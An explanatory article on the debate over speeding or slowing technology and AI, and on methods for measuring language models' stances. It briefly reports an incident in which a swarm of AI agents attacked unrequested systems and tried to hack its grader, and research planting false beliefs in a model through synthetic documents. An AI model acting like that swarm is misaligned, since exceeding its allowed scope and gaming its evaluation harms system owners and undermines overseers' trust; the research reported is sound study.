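# What AI language models believe about speeding up or slowing down technology

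## The dispute over technological speed, and the models asked about it

Whether technology should advance faster or slower is an old argument in economics, ethics and politics, and since about 2023 it has mainly been about artificial intelligence. Some investors, economists and engineers argue that new technology has made people richer and healthier and that delaying it harms people. Some researchers and campaigners, joined in September 2026 by the heads of several AI companies, argue that advanced AI is arriving faster than anyone can make it safe. Others care less about the overall pace than about which inventions come first.

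Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text one fragment at a time. People now ask them whether technology should speed up or slow down. Saying that a model "believes" in either is shorthand for saying that its answers tend to favor that side. Researchers can measure this tendency without settling whether models have beliefs in the sense that people do.

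The phrase "technological speed" covers three questions: how fast technology in general should advance, how fast AI should advance, and in what order technologies should arrive. Answering one doesn't settle the others. A person may want new reactors, quicker drug approval and supersonic aircraft, and still want AI research to stop. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for an enforced worldwide halt, though they say bans are usually not the best way to deal with a dangerous technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but still wants the companies that build it to slow down. "Should we slow technology down?" doesn't specify which of the three questions is meant,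 so two respondents can give opposite answers even if they agree on all three.

### The case for speed

Acceleration is the view that technology, or AI in particular, should advance faster, with few deliberate brakes. Its best-known statement is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Andreessen (2023). Many of its sentences begin "We believe", which makes them easy to turn into test items. Andreessen argues that growth can come from population, natural resources or technology. Populations are starting to shrink and resources are limited, so only technology can sustain growth. Because "everything good is downstream of growth", he concludes that a society that slows technology gives up everything else as well.

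Andreessen then makes several claims that a respondent could accept or reject separately. He argues that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology caused, and that markets choose what to build better than planners do. He wants people to push technological development forward deliberately, which he calls accelerationism. He also claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI would have prevented deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics.

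Andreessen's claim about AI depends on the premise that AI's dangers are small next to its benefits. His claims about growth do not establish this, and he does not argue for it separately. The manifesto mentions "existential risk", meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, only as one of the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology. A reader who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in ten can therefore agree with everything the manifesto says about growth and still reject its conclusion about AI.

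Progress studies is a milder relative. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen proposed it in *The Atlantic* in 2019, and Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019) reprints the central passage. By progress they mean the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organizational advancement that raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They complain that no broad movement tries to understand progress or pursues "the deeper goal of speeding it up". The field would study the people, institutions, policies and cultures that succeeded, and then "concoct policies and prescriptions" to repeat that success, a phrase quoted in AIER's *What is Progress Studies?* (2019). Some sociologists and scholars of technology objected that they had been studying these forces for decades. *On Progress* replies that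 the field's aim was new, since Collison and Cowen place the field closer to medicine than to biology.

Progress studies claims that people can find out what causes progress and that they should use this knowledge to get more of it. Neither claim settles how fast people should develop AI, because someone who wants faster progress overall may think that a particular technology threatens it.

### The case for choosing the order

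Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that they arrive in a safer order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats to human survival, and developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues give the fullest policy treatment in *Differential technology development* (2022), using clean energy as their model. To limit climate change, governments pushed low-emission power sources further ahead than the market would have, rather than abolishing power stations. Sandbrink and colleagues suggest the same approach for synthetic biology and AI, delaying or halting the technologies that raise a risk and advancing the ones that lower it.

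Protective technologies take several forms. Safety technologies modify the dangerous thing itself, as carbon capture does to a coal plant. The forum post *differential technology development preprint on the concept* defines defensive technologies as those that lower the risk without changing its source, and substitutes as those that deliver similar benefits with less danger.

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg, one of the co-authors, explains why the order in which technologies arrive matters so much. He starts from Bostrom's conjecture that unless research effectively stops, people will sooner or later obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them. If that is roughly right, people can't choose whether a dangerous technology arrives, but they can choose what is already in place when it does. Sandberg's example is a history in which vaccines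 or antibiotics came before long sea voyages. That order was scientifically possible and would have spared the Americas their great epidemics.

A respondent who accepts this position must also accept that someone can tell in advance which technologies will raise or lower a risk, and that someone can change their timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find only that both are "sometimes viable", and they offer the approach as one way to generate options rather than as a rule. The approach doesn't specify an overall speed, so a society could apply it whether it invents quickly or slowly.

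Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, filled that gap in the essay *My techno-optimism*, published in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that needless delay does harm, but treats AI as a special case and denies that the market will pick the right direction unaided. Buterin proposes "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means quickly building technologies that favour defenders over attackers, such as vaccines and air filtering against pandemics, secure software against hackers, and better tools for checking what is true. The "d" also stands for decentralization, because Buterin fears that a world body strong enough to stop a technology would itself be dangerous. Buterin differs from Sandbrink and colleagues mainly in emphasis, putting nearly all the effort into speeding up defence,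 while they list delay among the ordinary tools.

### The case for brakes

The precautionary principle is the rule that a serious possible harm can justify protective action before there is proof of the harm. Andreessen calls it "deeply immoral" and writes that its inventors meant to stop civilian nuclear power. Historians more often trace it to West German clean-air policy in the early 1970s. A larger problem with his attack is that the principle has a weak form and a strong form, which require very different things.

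The weak form of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, adopted by governments at the United Nations' Earth Summit in 1992. Governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out only one reason for delay, so most people can accept it. The strong form is in a statement that a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. It calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the link between cause and effect is uncertain, and it places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. Applied to AI, the strong form would require a developer to show that a model is safe before building it.

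The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the standard objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. If a regulator blocks a drug until its maker proves it safe, patients the drug would have saved may die. Taken literally, the principle forbids both approving the drug and refusing it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks, usually the new and vivid ones, and overlook the rest.

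Defenders reply by narrowing the rule. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), would apply it only where decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and face an outcome they could hardly accept. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), adds a consistency test, under which a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also condemn it for its side effects. Sunstein partly agreed with such views and accepted a separate principle for catastrophes.

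Even the narrowed rule is hard to apply to AI. Extinction is an unacceptable outcome with no reliable probabilities, but it is doubtful that AI meets Gardiner's condition about forgone gains. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and people with that kind of experience do not regard medical progress as a gain they can do without. Andreessen's argument about lives lost to deceleration is also precautionary, but it treats inaction as the hazard.

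The furthest position on this side is an enforced halt. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that has long warned about advanced AI, set out a draft treaty against artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their argument makes four claims, and a respondent can reject any of them. The first is that superintelligence built with anything like present methods carries at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction. The second is that researchers are not on course to make it safe before companies build it. The third is that no society accepts risks of that size elsewhere. The fourth is that states can verify a halt, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

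Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that upper limit to train. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, but people could keep using existing AI. The halt could last decades. The authors concede that it would forgo benefits, give up the American lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not exist. They can point to some public support, since tens of thousands of people signed a call in late 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it is safe.

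Sandberg's survey of past bans gives a rough test of whether limits on AI would work. Bans tend to hold when the technology needs large, visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when one authority decides. States banned blinding laser weapons before anyone used them in battle, and interest stayed low. Bans tend to fail when the technology is light and easy to copy and many parties want it badly, as the United States found when it tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. The chips that train AI resemble the technologies that were banned successfully, but the demand for AI and the ease of copying an algorithm make a ban more likely to fail, which is presumably why Scher and colleagues want limits on research as well as on hardware.

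### Statements that separate the positions

Much of what people say about technology is compatible with all of these views, so a useful test statement is one that people with some of the views accept and people with others reject. In the table, "open" means that people who hold the position could answer either way, and an asterisk marks a statement that doesn't help distinguish the positions because nearly everyone accepts it.

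| Statement | Question | Acceleration | Progress studies | Differential development | Defensive acceleration | Strong precaution | Enforced halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology has greatly raised living standards since the 18th century.* | General speed | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Society should deliberately make science and technology as a whole advance faster. | General speed | Agree | Agree | Open | Agree | Disagree | Open |
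| The maker of any new technology should have to prove it safe before using it. | General speed | Disagree | Open | Open | Open | Agree | Open |
| AI companies should make sure that their systems are safe.* | AI speed | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Slowing AI down would do more harm than good. | AI speed | Agree | Open | Open | Open | Disagree | Disagree |
| Governments should prohibit the largest AI training runs until scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe. | AI speed | Disagree | Open | Open | Open | Agree | Agree |
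| Public research money should go first to technologies that protect people from other technologies. | Order | Disagree | Open | Agree | Agree | Open | Open |
| Governments should sometimes delay a dangerous technology so that protective ones arrive first. | Order | Disagree | Open | Agree | Open | Agree | Agree |

The statement about safe systems is the most likely to mislead, because an answer such as "AI should advance responsibly" is compatible with every column. "Agree" is a generous reading of the manifesto, since Andreessen lists "trust and safety" among the enemy's labels. But the executives who opposed the slowdown of 2026 all endorsed safety while doing so.

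Progress studies commits its holders on only one of the statements that divide people, the one about science and technology as a whole. It leaves the rest open, so a questionnaire about AI alone could not detect it. The weak precautionary principle has no column because it would leave nearly all of the statements open. Amodei's position, "pacing", has no column either, but readers can still place it using the table, because someone who holds it rejects both the claim that slowing AI does more harm than good and the prohibition on large training runs.

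### The slowdown debate of 2026

Until recently, the heads of the largest AI companies all opposed slowing down, at least in practice. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that this changed on Saturday 12 September 2026, when the leaders of four laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Amodei published an essay in the morning. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, replied that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed soon after noon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed in the evening. Days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had resigned, publicly warning of the threat to humanity.

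Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that since about the summer AI had been speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the program that graded its work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

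The proposal had three steps: giving outside evaluators employee-level access at each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He explained that he had changed his mind because the models had improved. A pause in 2023 would have made little sense, in his view, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 he considered them a "gold mine", and thought an extra year or two would be worth having.

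Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed and wanted each laboratory to set its own safe pace, arguing that each has the incentive and the legal liability to do so. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, said that market forces were enough and no new laws were necessary. David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that American restraint would let China catch up, and challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei partly concedes the point about China, saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Chinese critics also seem to have objected; TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes the phrase "Cold War tactic". Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, add the profit motive and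 resistance from President Trump as obstacles.

Others accepted the slowdown but distrusted the people who offered to run it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but said that a handful of entities must not control it. The commentator Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A respondent's view on who should control a slowdown need not follow from any view about speed.

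On 30 November Amodei published a follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposes legislation on five principles: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. The speed limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new, more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic would try out a 14-day version. It had also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and news coverage, such as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), led with it. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI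 altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable".

Most of the criticism that followed came from people who wanted more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, put numbers on the measures for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
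|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same modelling, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These figures are medians of wide distributions from a group that favours a pause, and Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day figure is slightly too low. Still, the gap between six weeks and three days is too large for modelling choices alone to explain. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and negotiate an international slowdown. It doubts that a year or two is enough to learn how to make superintelligence safe.

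Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. In September, Häggström had compared the first essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when the only sensible thing is to stop. After the second essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The same complaint applies to Andreessen, who reaches the opposite conclusion. The disagreement between pacing and halting depends on how hard it is to make very capable AI safe, which neither side has demonstrated.

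"AI should slow down" can now mean anything from a 14-day wait to a ban lasting decades. Knowing that a person or a model agrees with the sentence is not very informative without also asking how much of a slowdown they support.

### How a language model comes to answer

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. In the first stage of training, developers run the function over an enormous body of text. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody writes a rule about technological speed. Scher and colleagues describe the result as hundreds of billions to trillions of weights that no one can adjust by hand to give a model a particular goal. They use this point to argue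 for a halt, but people who want faster AI describe the training the same way.

A language model's training text can include manifestos, treaty drafts and newspaper columns from every side of the debate. A model trained only to continue this text has no single position. It will continue a techno-optimist essay or a plea for a ban in the same spirit, depending on which opening it is given. The text also stops at some date, so a model whose training text ends before September 2026 learned about a debate in which the heads of the big laboratories had not yet called for a slowdown. Unless it can search the web, it will describe that older debate as the current one.

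Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Developers train it on sample answers written by people or other models. They then have people or other models rate its answers, and adjust its weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Many developers also publish a model specification, which describes how the model should behave, including on contested questions. During post-training, the model learns whether to take a side, list considerations or decline by default when asked a question such as "Should AI slow down?"

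The default can still shift after training, because a model's answer depends on all the text it is given. Companies that build products on a model usually put instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message, and most users never see them. The same model may answer differently when the system prompt casts it as an analyst at a venture fund than when it casts it as a safety adviser. Earlier turns of the conversation can also change the answer. So a model may answer one way in a company's app and another way when a researcher uses it without the app's instructions.

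Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user or developer can set how much they write. The final answer builds on that reasoning as well as on the question. A model that first writes two pages about the harms of delay and the chance of catastrophe may give a different answer than it would if it replied in one word, so the reasoning setting is one of the conditions of any test.

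Last comes chance. The model's output at each step is a list of probabilities, and the software usually draws the next token at random in proportion to them. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likeliest token. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* the probability of that token is

exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*) over all tokens *j*.

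Suppose a model must answer "faster" or "slower" and gives "slower" a score of 2 and "faster" a score of 1. At temperature 1, it will answer "slower" 73 percent of the time, so someone who asks only once has a 27 percent chance of getting the less common answer. At temperature 0.5, it will answer "slower" 88 percent of the time, and this approaches 100 percent as the temperature approaches zero. Chance has more effect on longer answers, because a different word early on can change the rest of the paragraph.

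## How a model's position is measured

The claim that a language model "implicitly believes" AI should speed up could mean that the model gives that answer when asked, that its choices tend to favor speeding up across many situations, or that something in its internal workings encodes the view. Each meaning needs its own evidence, and one can be true of a model when the others are not.

### What "belief" could mean

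A stated position is what a model says when someone asks for its view. A transcript is enough to establish it, but doesn't show whether the rest of the model's behaviour agrees. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed how much the two can differ by planting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. When a persuasive system prompt supplied the facts, the model used them even in indirect tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven after being told that cakes bake at 450°F. But it often gave them up when told to reason from first principles, or when a second model argued against it. After training on 40,000 synthetic documents that took a fact for granted, the model mostly kept to the fact under the same pressure. Even so, a model trained to accept a false law of gravity applied the law in physics problems but still identified it as an error when asked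 to criticise a text.

These were factual claims, whereas a view on technological speed is partly a value judgement. Researchers can still use two of the tests, checking whether the position also appears in related tasks and whether the model keeps it when someone argues against it.

Many philosophers treat belief and desire as dispositions to act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, in which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A model that favoured restraint in this sense would tend to rank research grants or draft a minister's briefing in ways that would slow technology down, whether or not it stated that preference. Its position on speed would depend on both its beliefs and its desires. Two models could both put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent but recommend opposite policies because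 one gives more weight to the cures that a delay would postpone.

To show that a model has a disposition, a researcher needs many varied choices that one underlying quantity can predict. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, built such a test for factual beliefs. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. They inferred a single hidden number between 0 and 1 from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

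So talking about beliefs helps predict what such models will do. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that a model believes anything. Their cases also differ from "Should AI slow down?" in having right answers.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubt that behaviour alone can reveal a model's stable beliefs, and propose looking inside the model. Economists encourage people to report their beliefs honestly by offering bets or paying for accurate forecasts, but a model can't be paid. Herrmann and Levinstein would call an internal pattern belief-like to the extent that it is accurate on questions with known answers, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. Applying this to a model's view on speeding up or slowing down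 technology would mean finding a pattern that stays the same when the question is reworded, and showing that altering it changes the model's advice.

Most research on models' opinions makes no claim about an inner state. *Large language model psychometrics* (2025), a review by Ye, Jin and colleagues, for example, defines an attitude as a systematic pattern of responses. Under this definition, a model's output can establish a lean toward speeding up or slowing down technology, provided there is enough output and it comes from more than one procedure.

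### Questions with short answers

The table shows what each method might look like if a researcher applied it to technological speed.

| Method | What the model might receive | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "Should AI development slow down?" | A passage of prose |
| Agreement scale | "Slowing AI down would do more harm than good", with options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" | A point on the scale |
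| Forced choice | Descriptions of two policies, with an instruction to reply only "A" or "B" | How often the model picks each one |
| Probability estimate | "What is the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100?" | A number |
| Coded writing | "Write a blog post about AI regulation" | A label for the stance of the post |
| Paired requests | "Argue for a pause in AI" and, separately, "Argue against a pause in AI" | The difference between the two responses |
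| Probe | A description of a policy | A prediction computed from the model's internal activity |

Asking a model directly is the simplest method, but the answers are among the hardest to interpret because developers train models in how to handle requests for an opinion. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company has used in training since early 2024, including answering in such a way that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts it as bias when a model presents political opinions as its own. A balanced answer may therefore show only that this training worked. It is also unclear whether the training covers questions about the speed of technology. The controversial subjects that Anthropic names include abortion, gun control and immigration, but not AI policy,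 so a model might withhold its view on those subjects but offer one on AI policy.

Agreement scales require a model to choose a position, and the first large surveys of models' opinions used them and similar multiple-choice questions. OpinionsQA, from 2023, took its questions from polls of Americans, and GlobalOpinionQA, which followed within months, took them from international surveys. Both compared the models' answers with those of groups of people. The models they tested are long out of date, and researchers have since criticized the format. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) object that such questions bear little resemblance to what users type, and cite evidence that models often take a different stance in free writing than on a multiple-choice form. Answers on an agreement scale can also reflect a model's tendency to agree with whatever statement it is given. Newer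 work mostly uses written answers coded for stance, paired requests or large sets of forced choices.

A forced choice prevents the model from answering with a balanced essay. It also produces an answer even if the model has no preference, so a single reply of "A" could reflect a firm ranking or something like a coin toss. Telling these apart requires repeating the question many times and measuring the share of "A" replies. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) turned such shares into a full scale of preferences, using a method explained below.

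Probability estimates are a good way to measure a model's position on the factual questions in the dispute. Smolin and Wilder found that for the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other answers. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary. However, nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk from AI against the outcome, so a model's accurate estimates about kidney disease are only indirect evidence that its estimate of that risk is accurate.

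A model's forecast of the risk from AI also doesn't show what the model would do about that risk. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025) gives a simple calculation. Suppose that dangers other than AI carry an existential risk of 0.1 percent a year, that AI built now would carry a risk of 10 percent, and that advanced AI would remove the other dangers. Waiting ten years then adds about 1 percentage point of risk from those other dangers, so the delay is worthwhile only if it brings AI's own risk below 9 percent. To infer a model's position on speed from its forecast, a researcher has to ask both how dangerous AI is and how much safer a delay would make it.

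### Longer answers and internal activity

People mostly use models to produce text, and that text can favour one side of an issue even when nobody asked for an opinion. Röttger and colleagues built IssueBench from 212 political issues and 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about", all taken from real conversations. They worded each issue neutrally, positively and negatively, which gives about 2.5 million possible prompts. They ran a sample of 636,000 on eight models, five times each. Another model then labelled every response as a refusal or on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con". Compared with human labels, its labels sometimes confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook a response for an issue as one against it, or the reverse.

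All eight models had a default stance on at least 70 percent of the neutrally worded issues, meaning that at least half of a model's responses on the issue got the same label. The issues include "AI regulation" and "the societal impact of AI". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was among its most consistently neutral on the second, but this reveals little about its views on speed. A writer can support AI regulation and still oppose any delay, and the label "neutral" covers both an even list of pros and cons and a firm view that the answer depends on the case. Measuring views on speed would require issues such as "a pause on large AI training runs" and labels for how much of a slowdown the text supports.

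Paired requests test whether a model serves both sides of an issue equally well. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. A grader model scored each pair for even-handedness and recorded refusals and whether the responses acknowledged opposing views. Two grader models from different companies agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders on a similar task. OpenAI instead asks about each of 100 topics in five ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative, and checks whether the quality of the answer changes.

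*Clash of Languages* (2026), which adapts the Anthropic rubric, subtracts the refusal and hedging scores for the "pro" request from those for the "con" request. The difference shows which side the model handled worse, which a percentage of even-handed pairs doesn't. It would be positive if a model hedged more when arguing against a pause than when arguing for one.

Scores from different versions of the test are hard to compare. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 all scored 90 or 91 percent for even-handedness, and Grok 4.3 scored 53. Six months earlier, Anthropic had given Grok 4 a score of 96. Changes in the model, the prompts or the settings may explain the gap. More fundamentally, the test can miss a model's own position, because a model can write equally good essays for and against a pause on request and still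 recommend a pause whenever a user leaves the choice to it.

A probe is a small separate program that predicts a model's position from its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text, rather than from its output. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the activations that an outcome's description produced, how strongly a model would favour that outcome. In larger models, these predictions came close to matching the model's actual choices.

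A probe can also detect the wrong thing. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true, with over 80 percent accuracy on common facts. After they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. Researchers caught the error because they knew the right answers, which they don't for contested claims. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude some claims from such tests, including the claim that AI will surpass human intelligence within a decade. Mazeika and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the model's own choices as the correct answers, but any fault in those choices then carries over to the probe. Probes also require access to a model's internals, which outsiders have only for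 open models.

### From pairwise choices to a scale

In the pairwise method, Mazeika and colleagues describe two states of the world, *x* and *y*, ask the model which it would prefer, and accept only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeat each question and swap the order of the options, so that any tendency to pick the first one cancels out. They then calculate the share of trials in which the model picked *x*.

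They then assume that each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the model favours it, which varies from trial to trial. The utility of *x* follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μx and variance σx². The model picks *x* whenever the number drawn for *x* is higher than the one drawn for *y*. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The chance of preferring *x* to *y* is therefore

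Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the means are equal, this is Φ(0), or 50 percent. A computer then searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed shares.

In an invented example, a model chooses between pairs of technology policies. Policy A gives public money to protective technologies, policy B makes AI companies wait 60 days before using a new model to improve the next one, and policy C bans the largest training runs. All three have a variance of ½, so the square root equals 1 and can be ignored. The model picks A over B in 84 percent of trials, which puts A 1 unit above B because Φ(1) is 0.84. It picks B over C in 69 percent, which puts B half a unit above C because Φ(0.5) is 0.69. A is then 1.5 units above C. Since Φ(1.5) is 0.93, A should beat C in about 93 percent of trials if all three policies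 fit on a single scale, and the researcher can check whether it does.

A result near 93 percent would support the single scale. If A beat C in only 75 percent of trials, the order would hold but the assumption of equal variances would fail. The scale could still fit with unequal variances, which allow any figure above 69 percent. Below 69 percent, no means and variances fit. The model's choice between A and C might then depend on something that doesn't affect the other two comparisons, such as how drastic a ban is. Below 50 percent, the preferences are circular (A over B, B over C and C over A), and no ranking can describe them.

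Three policies are too few for a serious test, because the variances can be adjusted to fit many different results. With 150 policies there are 11,175 pairs and only 300 means and variances to fit, so a good fit is much harder to get by luck. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The fitted scale also predicted choices more accurately for larger models. They used the same method to place 150 American policy proposals on a scale, in areas such as healthcare, education and immigration. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the approach to a single policy field, and researchers could do the same for technology.

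The scale has no natural zero, because adding 10 to every mean leaves every prediction unchanged. The method can therefore show that a model ranks a 60-day wait above a ban, but it can't show whether the model ranks either policy above "no new restrictions" unless a researcher includes that option.

### Runs, wordings, neutral answers and refusals

Ye and colleagues call a test reliable if its results are stable across time, contexts and raters, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. If a model always replied "AI should advance responsibly", the test would be perfectly reliable but not valid.

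Chance affects each answer a model gives, so a reliable measurement needs repeated runs. If a model picks a policy in 84 percent of 50 independent runs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. With 10 runs it is about 23. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had models play a game in which the highest-scoring move carried a penalty, such as shutdown or deletion, or a lower-scoring move earned free time. They tested each penalty or reward at 11 intensities, with 50 runs at each. Intensity had a statistically significant effect on the choices in 23 of 48 combinations of model and stimulus, but only four or five combinations (the paper gives both figures) showed a coherent trade-off. With one run per setting, a researcher could easily have mistaken noise for a trade-off. The scenarios concerned the model's own fate rather than technology policy,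 so the study is more relevant to how positions are measured than to what models believe about technology.

Models that reason before answering need to generate new reasoning for each run. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, then drew several answers from each. About half of the variation in the answers was due to differences between the lines of reasoning, so ten answers drawn from one line carry about as much information as two independent answers. Even a survey of AI risk that covers 241 models needs repeated runs of each, because testing more models doesn't make the measurement of each one more precise.

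Measuring a model's position also requires asking the same question in several forms. Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, gave models about 1,400 moral dilemmas in May 2023, using three phrasings and both orders of the options. They distinguish certainty, how reliably a model gives the same answer to one form of a question, from consistency, whether its answer stays the same across forms. A model with no opinion that always picks the first option would be completely certain on every form, but its answer would change when the options were reversed. Shi and Scherrer treat an answer as a fixed opinion only when it scores high on both measures.

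A forced-choice question records a preference even when a model would have given a neutral answer if allowed. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, between 48 and 100 percent of the answers were neutral. Excluding the neutral answers made the stated rankings a better guide to what the models chose in concrete dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between its stated rankings and its choices rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

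But when Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained to rank anything. A survey of views on speed would do best to ask questions both with and without a neutral option and report both results. If it counted only decisive answers, a model that answers "depends" nine times in ten and "pause" once would wrongly look like an advocate of a pause.

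Refusals can hide a lean in a similar way. Suppose a model receives 100 requests to argue for a ban on large training runs and 100 to argue against one. It refuses 30 of the first group and none of the second, and the essays it writes are equally good. Comparing only the finished essays would show no lean, even though users who want the case for a ban often don't get it. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of international conflicts, therefore counts full refusals, partial refusals and one-sided refusals separately. One Qwen model fully refused 22 percent of requests and partly refused another 21 percent, while a Gemma model refused fewer than 1 percent. An average over the answered requests would describe nearly all of the Gemma model's behaviour but little more than half of the Qwen model's.

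### Putting the positions on one line

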